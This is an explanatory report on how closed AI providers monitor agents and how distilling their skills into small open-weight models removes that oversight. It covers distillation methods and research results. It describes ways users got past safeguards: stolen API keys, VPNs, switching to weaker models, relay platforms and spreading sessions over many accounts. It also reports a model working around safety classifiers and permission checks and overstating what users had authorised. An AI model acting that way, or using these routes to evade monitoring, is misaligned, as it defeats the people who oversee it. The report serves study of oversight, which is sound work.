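# Open-weight AI agents distilled from closed models and the loss of provider monitoring

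## Closed models, open weights, distillation and agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task on a computer in a series of small steps, with a language model choosing each step. The strongest models for this work are closed, meaning that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download, and some of these gained part of their skill from closed models through a training method called distillation. An agent built on such a model can run on its user's own computer. The company behind the closed model then has no logs of the agent's activity and can't stop it by closing the user's account.

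### Weights

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a modest amount of code that uses them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes of a neural network. During training, the network processes an example, and if the result is wrong, an algorithm strengthens or weakens connections to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, and the file stores the resulting weights. For a leading model, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the whole process costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

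Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone with a copy can do nearly everything with the model that its developer can, including running it, studying it, sharing it, and training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning may change which requests the model refuses.

A closed model's developer keeps the weights private, while an open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone. Closed models differ in how much access outsiders get. Some are available only to the company's own staff, and some only inside one app. Many are available to other people's programs through an API (application programming interface), and a few developers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers. A developer can restrict or withdraw any of these kinds of access later, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

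*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no equivalent way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models. Hugging Face could delete the page, which would deter casual users, but copies already downloaded would still work. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) listed this irreversibility as one of five properties of open weights, along with broader access, easier customisation, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate use. *Toward a Threat Actor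 Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) starts from these five properties.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though people often use them interchangeably. In the strict sense, open source also covers the training code and information about the training data, so that others could rebuild the model. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some releases carry a licence that limits use, but a licence can't by itself prevent prohibited uses. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

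### Where a model runs

Running a model means loading its weights onto chips and feeding it text. This is usually done in one of three ways, and the difference that matters for monitoring is who owns the chips.

A closed model runs on servers that belong to its developer or to a cloud company that works with the developer. The user's device sends the prompt to a server, which processes it and sends back a response, as Oberoi (2026) explains to general readers in *Meta’s latest AI model wants to live on your PC*.

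An open-weight model can run on the servers of a host, a company that takes the published weights and sells access to the model. To the user, this feels like the developer's own service, but the prompts go to the host, and the developer may never learn of them.

Or the user can run the copy on a machine of their own. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, describes doing so on a 2022 Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory. She loads Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, into a desktop program, LM Studio, and has used it to split one script into five or six modules and to write tests. No model provider takes part in this. Plenty of people want the arrangement for that very reason: sensitive documents stay on the premises, and the model works without an internet connection. (A rented cloud server falls somewhere in between, since the user controls the model and somebody else owns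 the hardware.)

The same weights can be used in several of these arrangements at once. Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model for agents, in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced first-day support in both llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and Inference Endpoints, Hugging Face's hosting service.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student has its own weights, and its developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights to train it.

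The word comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who worked at Google and had a practical difficulty. A simple way to make almost any system more accurate was to train many networks and average their answers, but such an ensemble could be too slow and costly to offer to large numbers of users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that one small model could take over what an ensemble had learned. (That line of work, under the name "model compression", goes back to 2006, according to the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015).)

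Hinton and colleagues developed a more general way to make the transfer, using the probabilities that a teacher gives to wrong answers. A network that classifies pictures gives every possible label a probability. For a photo of a BMW, it might give "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" one many times smaller. A bare label omits this information, so they trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. They first flattened the probabilities with a setting called the temperature, so that the small values would count.

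On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student at first answered "3" too rarely, but after they corrected the one setting responsible, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

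Recognizing digits is an easy task, and the work long predates today's chatbots, but Hinton and colleagues also made a general point that still applies. They argued that it is more useful to think of what a network has learned as a mapping from inputs to outputs than to identify it with the network's particular weights, as people tend to do. If so, guarding a model's weights does not necessarily prevent others from copying its skills. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights. A distiller does not need to steal them, because a language model's written answers can be enough to train another model, and anyone with an ordinary account can collect those answers.

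Developers routinely distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate way to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Meta, for example, distilled its open-weight Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, which is available only through Meta's API, according to Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*.

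The dispute is over distillation without the consent of the teacher model's owner. In the same post, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts and against its terms. Anthropic calls this a "distillation attack". "Unauthorised distillation" is a more neutral term that covers any distillation that breaks the provider's terms or access rules. Releasing a model with open weights is not, on its own, evidence that its makers did this.

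### Agents

At an Anthropic conference in May 2025, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop." Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that several speakers there had already used the word without defining it. A tool here is any action a program can carry out in response to the model's output, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or running a command.

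Suppose someone asks an agent to find the train tickets from a work trip to Lyon, add them up and fill in the expense form. A small program on the user's computer passes the request to the model, along with a list of the available tools. The model can only produce text, so it writes out a request to search the mailbox for "Lyon". The program runs the search and returns four messages. One is a cancellation, so the model requests the attachments of the other three, adds up the prices and enters the total in the form. The form returns an error because it needs a project code. The model searches last month's form for one, finds two and asks the user which to use. After the user answers, the model fills in the field, saves the form and writes that the job is done. That last message contains no tool request, so the program ends the loop.

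Nobody wrote those steps down in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows on this basis. In a workflow, developers fix the sequence in code, while in an agent the model directs the process and each result (four messages, an error) affects its next choice. Developers often limit the number of rounds in case the loop would otherwise never finish. The record of one whole run, with what the model observed, wrote and did at each step, is called a trajectory. Investigators can use it to look for misuse, and others can use it to train another model to do the same work.

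The program that runs the loop is often simple, and it works the same way wherever the model runs. The download page for Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives a one-line command that makes Muse Glimmer the default model of Hermes, an existing agent program. Every round of the loop sends a request to the provider if the model is closed, whereas requests to a local copy stay on the machine. The mailbox and the expense form may still be on someone else's service.

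### The missing company

Rules on the use of AI models have relied on a company that sits between the user and the model. As Casper and colleagues point out, that company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its policies because every request passes through an API it controls. A downloaded copy runs without such a company. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reviewed an existing set of safety protocols and found that many of them assume a developer who can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself. After an open release, they write, developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source. Distillation can extend this loss to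 companies that did not choose to publish, since a developer can keep its own weights safe and still find similar skills in a file that anyone can run. The amount of oversight lost depends on how much the company had, and Tse and colleagues concede that even closed providers have only limited knowledge of what people ultimately do with their models.

### Open-weight and small

Some open-weight models are too large to run on a laptop. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published in October 2026, has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Muse Glimmer, also open-weight, has 30 billion and is small enough for a Mac or PC with a single consumer graphics chip (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, the weights of Mistral Large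 4 take up about 500 gigabytes and those of Muse Glimmer about 15. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that the largest of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face was roughly 400 times the size of the smallest. Small models can also be closed. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and customers can't download it.

The larger an open-weight model is, the fewer people can run it without a hosting company. The largest take so much computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune that Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Most other people who want a trillion-parameter model will use a host, so there is still a company between them and the model, even if it isn't the one that trained it.

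Mozilla estimates that open models lag behind closed ones by about four months, but that figure is for the best open-weight models of any size, and someone with one graphics card may be unable to run them. Distillation affects the capability available to that person more than it affects the four-month lag, because it is a way to make a model that fits on the card more skilled.

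## What a provider sees and can stop when an agent runs on its service

Suppose the agent that fills in the Lyon expense form uses a closed model. Over the rounds of the loop, the provider receives the text of the four messages, the three attachments and the form's error, but not the rest of the mailbox. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the tools for running commands and using a browser as "client-side", meaning they run on the customer's machine and Anthropic receives only the results sent back to it.

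A provider monitors agents using this text and what it knows about the account. It can check who is paying and where they are, log the session, and screen it with classifiers. It can also link the account to others, refer it to an investigator, close it, or report it to the authorities, and it can change or withdraw the model. Attackers have found ways around most of these measures.

### Account, payment and region

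A session begins with an account or an API key, which is a long password that a program sends with each request. The provider has an email address, the request's network address and, if the service isn't free, a payment method. It uses these to decide whether to serve the request and how cautiously. OpenAI is stricter with accounts that it assesses as higher risk. Anthropic sends security work that could help either attackers or defenders through a verification programme (Guru, Moix and Klein, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026).

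It is easy to invent account details or steal keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking activist who ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for keys left there by mistake, then rotated through the working ones so that the campaign's traffic mixed with that of the keys' owners. The activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14. Account checks don't help in such a case because each account belongs to a real customer with a real payment card.

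Providers enforce regional limits by checking the user's network address, so a user can get around them with a VPN, which routes traffic through a computer in another country. OpenAI does not allow access from China, but its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that got in through VPNs. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, which helped OpenAI work out where they were.

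### Logs and how long they last

Programs and people can search the log of a session after it ends. How much of the session the provider keeps depends on the company, the model and the contract. The table below lists the defaults for OpenAI and Google's cloud business, along with those in Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic uses "Covered Models" to mean its most capable models, currently the Fable and Mythos series.

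| Service | What it keeps for abuse monitoring | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results, up to 30 days | Content from customers that OpenAI has approved |
| Google, Gemini API | Prompts, added context and outputs, 55 days | None stated |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that look suspicious, up to 90 days | Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement |
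| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Projects that the model's developer exempts |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | Prompts and outputs, 30 days | Eligible organisations with a zero-retention arrangement |

Most of the exceptions are zero data retention contracts, under which the provider processes a request and then discards the text. Even under these contracts, providers can keep some data. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years regardless of the contract, and it keeps the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic also retains classifier results for customers whose text it doesn't store. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law.

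Two agents doing identical work on the same model can also leave very different records, depending on who runs the loop. If Anthropic runs it, through its Claude Managed Agents service, the transcripts persist until the customer deletes them, and zero retention is not available. If the customer's own program runs it, a zero-retention contract can cover nearly everything.

If the provider keeps no text, nobody can reread an early session in light of a later one. Keeping logs for 30 days leaves the same problem for an operation that lasts months, unless the provider flags something in the early sessions before their logs are deleted.

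### Classifiers

Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for restricted help, or when the model provides it. Anthropic can then block the exchange, switch to another model or just flag the exchange on the record. When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 fires, a less capable model, Opus 5, takes over the request. At Fable's launch in June 2026, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying at the time that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

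OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests and also uses classifiers to check the conversation. According to a summary of the GPT-5.6 safeguards by the security company NeuralTrust, a fast classifier flags anything about cyberattacks or biology, and a slower model then checks whether the answer breaks the rules. Other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer for a further check.

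These systems can block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Some users send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. On OpenAI's own tests of such "jailbreaks" for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving about one in twelve for the classifiers to catch.

Other users move to an older model. Anthropic found a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Its biology classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weak ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic counts this as a partial success because it judged the help to be mainly clerical. A grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, is harder to count as one. Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, and no classifier blocked it because the stated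 aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge can help someone who wants to strengthen one.

Classifiers also block people who have good reasons to ask. Anthropic accepted this for biologists using Fable 5 because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

A separate kind of monitor checks for misbehaviour by the agent itself, whatever its user wants. OpenAI added one to every use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". OpenAI also reports in the system card that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic says such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

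### Why one flag is not enough

When almost all accounts are innocent, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts with 10 sessions each, and 10 of those accounts are malicious in every session. Its classifier catches 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones.

The classifier flags 90 of the 100 malicious sessions and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At fifteen minutes per flag, an investigator would need more than 2,500 hours to review them all.

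Suppose the provider opens a case only when an account has at least three flags. If the classifier's errors are independent, an innocent account has about a 120 × 0.001³ chance of reaching three, where 120 is the number of ways to pick three sessions out of ten. That is roughly one in 8 million, or 0.12 expected false cases across the million accounts. Each malicious account is almost certain to reach three flags, so investigators would open ten cases, very probably all against malicious accounts.

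With real classifiers, one wrong flag makes another on the same person's next session more likely, so the errors are not independent. This happens because the errors depend on what a session contains, and people tend to do the same sort of work from one day to the next. A virologist's questions look alarming day after day, as do those of someone who tests a bank's defences for a living. Suppose that all 10,000 false flags fall on 2,000 such people, with half of each person's sessions flagged. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but now about 1,890 innocent accounts reach three flags, compared with ten malicious ones.

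The classifier's misses cluster in the same way, because wording that gets past it once will probably get past it again. An attacker who guesses the rule can also spread 100 sessions over 100 accounts, so no account reaches three.

### Linking accounts and investigating them

The provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same person before it can count that person's flags across them. It compares registration details, network addresses and habits, and treats matching accounts as a cluster. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), at least one email address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages for a known hacking group. In another case, OpenAI (2025) tied several accounts to Russian-speaking criminals partly because it saw them post evidence of their work on a Telegram channel.

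Proxy resellers, who sell access to a closed model through their own accounts, make this much harder. The orthopoxvirus application came from a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic linked the reseller to other resellers because the account's logins came through proxies shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. But a flag on a reseller's account doesn't show which customer caused it. A provider also can't link activity on its own service to what happens elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different companies' models at different stages of their work.

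A person then has to decide what the cluster is doing. Google's reviewers may write to the customer and ask. The most useful information often comes from outsiders or from the operators' own carelessness. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers at the All Eyes on Wagner project. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's report had asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which described their objectives and how they hoped to avoid detection by social media platforms. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also draws on evidence from victims, combining what Google sees on Gemini with evidence from Mandiant, its business that helps companies after a break-in.

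Investigators may be unable to tell what a user intends even when they can read all the text. Anthropic banned the accounts of the scientists in its biology cases, though it does not assert that they meant harm.

### Bans, reports and changes to the model

Google's policy for the Gemini API starts with an email to the customer, escalates to temporary limits and suspension, and allows permanent closure of the account as a last resort. A ban stops every agent on the account at once, because its next request to the model goes unanswered, but it doesn't stop the person from opening another account.

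A provider can report misuse to the authorities, other AI companies and victims, which can help stop activity that a ban would not. Anthropic contacted all three after it found criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group using Claude. But the provider has to rely on others to act on the information.

The provider can also change the service for everyone. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the behaviour of the most dangerous accounts they had studied. A provider can also withdraw a model altogether, which is quick but affects every customer. Anthropic had to do this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with a government order, rather than in response to a misuse case, according to the company's statement in Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory*.

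### What monitoring has caught

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to study, so these are not a random sample even of the banned accounts. Four in five had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise.

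The account with the highest possible risk score, 100, belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary, freely available security testing tools, and the agent broke into government and infrastructure targets with little human direction. The account stood out because the agent chained techniques together, deciding for itself what to do next and which data to collect. A list of its techniques would not have singled it out, since it used 30 and several low-risk accounts used more. A monitor can detect this chaining only by following a run over many steps, and Anthropic is now building detectors for it.

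In a second case, a buyer used Claude and browser agents to run the back office of a procurement business. The agents compared prices for about 40 items per tender and merged the spreadsheets. Anthropic writes that the requests looked "individually mundane", and a classifier that read them one at a time would have had little reason to flag them. The buyer's briefings to a director revealed the purpose, because they explained how to get goods to a Russian recipient through a third country and called this a way to evade European trade controls.

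In a third case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The application named a military research institute, so Anthropic's staff investigated further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent their traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service, which hid the content. But the developers' own accounts were outside that service, and there they had used Claude to help build the platform and had mentioned academic customers who were unhappy about blocked requests.

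Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified the authorities and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention contracts.

These cases support monitoring in one respect, because only the providers could have pieced them together from single requests. They also suggest that monitoring usually just delays a determined user and causes them extra trouble. The cases come from the companies' own accounts, which leave out whatever the companies missed.

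### The privacy objection

An agent's log can reveal far more than a chat because it contains whatever the agent opened. In the Lyon example, that includes emails from colleagues and hotels who had no agreement with the model's provider.

Business customers have pressed this objection hardest. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for organisations with zero-retention contracts. Many of these organisations, especially in regulated industries, told the company they couldn't easily use the models on those terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some of the reasons. Rules limit who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and a firm that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts.

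Anthropic replied that it needs to store conversations to detect some kinds of misuse. A system that checks each request and then discards it can't detect an attack spread over many sessions and accounts, or a stolen key that shows up only when today's traffic is compared with last week's. Anthropic also said that it limits access to the stored conversations. By default no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only in cases such as an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic also says it doesn't train on the data without permission.

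This did not satisfy the customers, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company ended the requirement in September. By then OpenAI had announced a different arrangement in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across sessions, while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Staff can see the type of activity and how serious it is, and can act on that, but they can't read the text unless the customer chooses to share it. Anthropic's new system also lets customers store the logs themselves. It sends flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

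Both designs keep the automated search across sessions, but the provider's staff read less of the traffic or none of it. This may be an improvement when a key is stolen, since the key's owner knows best which traffic is theirs. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to find people to deal with the alerts. The designs work less well if the customer is an intermediary whose own users are the problem, like the partners in the chikungunya case. Such a partner would at least receive the alerts, but somebody there would have to read them and be willing to lose those users' business.

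Anthropic's zero-retention contracts don't cover individuals on its Free, Pro or Max plans. If they allow their chats to be used for training, Anthropic may keep a version without their names for up to five years.

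## How an agent's skills are copied into a small model

Someone who wants an agent that no provider can monitor can save a closed model's outputs and train a small open-weight model on them. This is distillation much as Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015, but their student model learned from the larger model's probabilities, which an outsider can't see here. The student now also has to learn how to work through a task, not just how to label a picture.

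### Matching probabilities and matching text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the next token is a draw from those probabilities. In classic distillation, if T(v) is the teacher's probability for a token v at some position and S(v) is the student's, the usual measure of the gap between them is

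loss = Σ T(v) × ln[T(v) / S(v)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, write the goal of training as the average of such a measure over every position in the text. It is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Suppose an agent is about to act on a web page. The teacher gives "click" a probability of 0.7, "scroll" 0.2 and "search" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is 0.184, and training reduces it by moving some of the student's probability to "click".

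An outsider can't calculate this without the teacher's numbers. People who distil from proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude have access only to the generated text (*SODA*, 2026). Researchers call this the "black-box" setting, in contrast to "white-box" methods, which use the teacher's probabilities or other internal values (*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2025).

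The outsider can still aim at the same target, because the loss above splits into two terms:

loss = Σ T(v) × ln T(v) − Σ T(v) × ln S(v)

The ln T(v) term depends only on the teacher, so training the student does not change it. The ln S(v) term, including its minus sign, is the average of −ln S(v) over tokens drawn at the teacher's frequencies. Ordinary text from the teacher consists of such draws, so the outsider collects that text and trains the student to minimise the negative log-likelihood, −ln S(v), for each token in it.

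In the example, if the teacher writes "click", the student's loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.916. If the teacher reached the same page in ten runs and chose to click seven times, scroll twice and search once, the student's average loss would be 0.986. That is the original 0.184 plus 0.802 from the teacher's unpredictability, which no student can remove.

In practice, ten runs almost never reach the same page by the same route, so the student's training data usually contains only one of the teacher's possible actions at each position. If the teacher clicked, the data doesn't show that scrolling was also reasonable. The outsider has to make up for this with more text. The training itself is easy, and *SODA* describes it as the dominant approach in the black-box setting. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), the students learned from 4,000 of the teacher's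 responses, and the training changed only a small set of added weights.

### What a trajectory adds

A trajectory differs from a question-and-answer pair, which contains a prompt and the teacher's reply, because it also contains text that neither the user nor the teacher wrote. In the Lyon example, this text included the four messages from the mailbox and the error from the form.

Kang and colleagues split each step into a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the tool returned. They leave the observations out of the loss:

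loss = −Σ ln S(thought and action at step t | the task and everything before step t)

The student still reads the observations, because they are part of "everything before step t", but it is not trained to predict them. It is trained only on the tokens it will have to generate itself when it runs as an agent. Observations, such as emails from the mailbox, will always come from outside the model. Training the student to predict them too would partly train it to memorise other people's web pages and emails.

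*AgentTune* (2026) measured the effect of including tool outputs in the training loss, using a very small student (0.5 billion parameters) on CUAD, a test on legal documents. The student scored 45.8 without them and 41.0 with them.

Trajectories also record mistakes and repairs that a final answer leaves out. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to make a program work with a new version of a library. The agent replaces an outdated command everywhere, finds that this breaks something else, undoes the change, writes a small local fix and runs all the tests again. A question-and-answer pair would contain only the local fix, while the trajectory also shows the student model when to run the full tests and what to do after they fail.

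Kang and colleagues trained some small models on a teacher's written reasoning alone, and others on trajectories in which the teacher searched Wikipedia or ran code. The teacher was an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and the students had between 0.5 and 7 billion. On average over eight sets of factual and mathematical questions, the 0.5-billion student trained on trajectories matched the 1.5-billion student trained on written reasoning, and the 1.5-billion student trained on trajectories matched the 3-billion one trained on reasoning. A small model can't memorise many facts or do reliable arithmetic, but it can learn when to look something up or run a calculation.

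### A web agent trained on invented tasks

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) used Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro to train Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters. For training, they used WebArena, a set of six websites that researchers run on their own servers: a forum like Reddit, a copy of the code-sharing site GitLab, a shop, the shop's administration pages, a wiki and a map.

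The training required thousands of varied tasks, which are tedious to write by hand, so a model invented 250 people, each with a job, skills and hobbies. For every person and site, Gemini explored the site for up to 20 steps and then proposed two tasks that the person might want done there, which gave 3,000 tasks in all. Gemini explored the site first so that the tasks would refer to posts, products and users that existed there. For Liam O'Connor, an invented graphic designer, it proposed finding a forum post about urban exploration and replying with a comment on "the value of texture and grit".

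For each task, Gemini also wrote a hint describing what success would look like. In Liam's case, his comment had to appear on the page of a suitable post.

Next, Gemini attempted each task as an agent on a freshly reset site, without the hint, the persona or the record of the exploration. Gemini then judged the attempt, this time with the hint. It read the actions, the reasoning and the final page, and looked at the first and last screenshots. It then answered whether the agent had gone round in loops, whether it had caused side effects, how efficient it had been and whether it had succeeded. Lù and Reddy put success last so that the judge would consider possible problems before giving a verdict.

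The judge passed 2,322 runs, which averaged seven steps each. Each step became one training example, for a total of 16,353. In each example, the student reads the task and the current page, as a text outline and a screenshot, and learns to write the reasoning and action that Gemini wrote at that point. Lù and Reddy trained the student on the whole set twice, which takes 12 to 16 hours on eight data-centre chips.

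They then tested it on WebArena, with new tasks that people had written, and on four other benchmarks.

| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (the training sites, new tasks) | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that depend on images) | 28.5% | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| WorkArena L1 (basic tasks in unseen business software) | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| WorkArena++ L2 (longer tasks in the same software) | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% |
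| MiniWoB (single skills, such as clicking and typing) | 63.2% | 69.0% | 74.7% |

On WebArena, where the sites were familiar, the student closed about half of the gap to its teacher. WorkArena is better evidence that the student learned something general, because the benchmark runs on ServiceNow, a business platform that looks nothing like the training sites. The student gained 18.2 points there, but more than half of that gain came from catalogue orders. It completed 87 of 90 orders, up from 52, after practising on a shop during training. On list-filtering tasks, it succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts both before and after training.

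On WorkArena++, where tasks can take up to 50 steps, the student closed less than a fifth of the gap. The untrained 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 tied with the trained student on WebArena but scored 18.9% on WorkArena++, about twice the student's score. Lù and Reddy think longer tasks benefit from a larger model, and 2,322 trajectories did not make up for the difference in size.

### Which parts of the data mattered

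Lù and Reddy repeated the training with parts of the process missing. Of these removals, the largest loss came from dropping the teacher's reasoning and keeping only its actions, which cut the student's WebArena score from 41.5% to 33.6%. Scores were lower still when they kept the reasoning but cut each passage short. The student scored 31.0% with passages cut off at 500 characters, no better than before training, and 26.8% at 250 characters. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to stop mid-thought.

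Without the judge, the training set grew to 2,999 runs, including failures, and the score fell to 37.0%. In a comparison between two sets of 600 runs, removing the hints lowered the score by 2.4 points, or about nine tasks out of 381. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much, so the value of the hints is less certain than the value of the reasoning. Removing the hints also changed the judge's verdict on 21% of the runs. Nobody has checked the judge's verdicts against human ones.

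Adding training data raised the student's score by smaller and smaller amounts. The student scored 32.0% with 285 trajectories, 37.0% with 715, and 40.2% with 1,430. The last 892 trajectories added only 1.3 points.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, also gained little from a small training set. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model on 124 trajectories from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its score on Terminal-Bench, an 89-task test of command-line work, rose from 33.7% to 36.0%, or two more tasks. The trained model read far less text per task, about 223,000 tokens compared with 595,000. They got a higher score without training the model. They compared its internal activity when it read successful and failed GPT-5.6 runs, then shifted that activity in the successful direction before each response. This brought the score to 39.3%, on the same benchmark that the trajectories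 came from.

The choice of teacher made more difference to Lù and Reddy's results than the number of examples. They trained an older 8-billion-parameter student on runs from three Gemini models. The student of Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.2% on WebArena, that of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.0%, and that of the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash 24.9%. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro at WebArena itself (53.8% compared with 51.2%). It had done worse on the invented tasks, especially on the map site, where it succeeded 45% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 78%. So a distiller can't just pick the model at the top of the leaderboard. (The judge was also Gemini 3 Pro, and it may have been kinder to runs that resembled its own.)

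A student also seems to learn less when the teacher shows less of its reasoning. For the main experiment, Lù and Reddy set Gemini 3 Pro to think briefly. When they used runs from the same model with a high thinking budget, the 9-billion-parameter student scored only 24.4%, below its score before any training, though the teacher's own success rate was only a little lower at that setting. Lù and Reddy think that more of the model's reasoning was hidden and replaced by a summary, so the student had less to learn from. They haven't tested this separately. If they are right, providers can make a model harder to copy by hiding or summarising its reasoning, and some do this on purpose.

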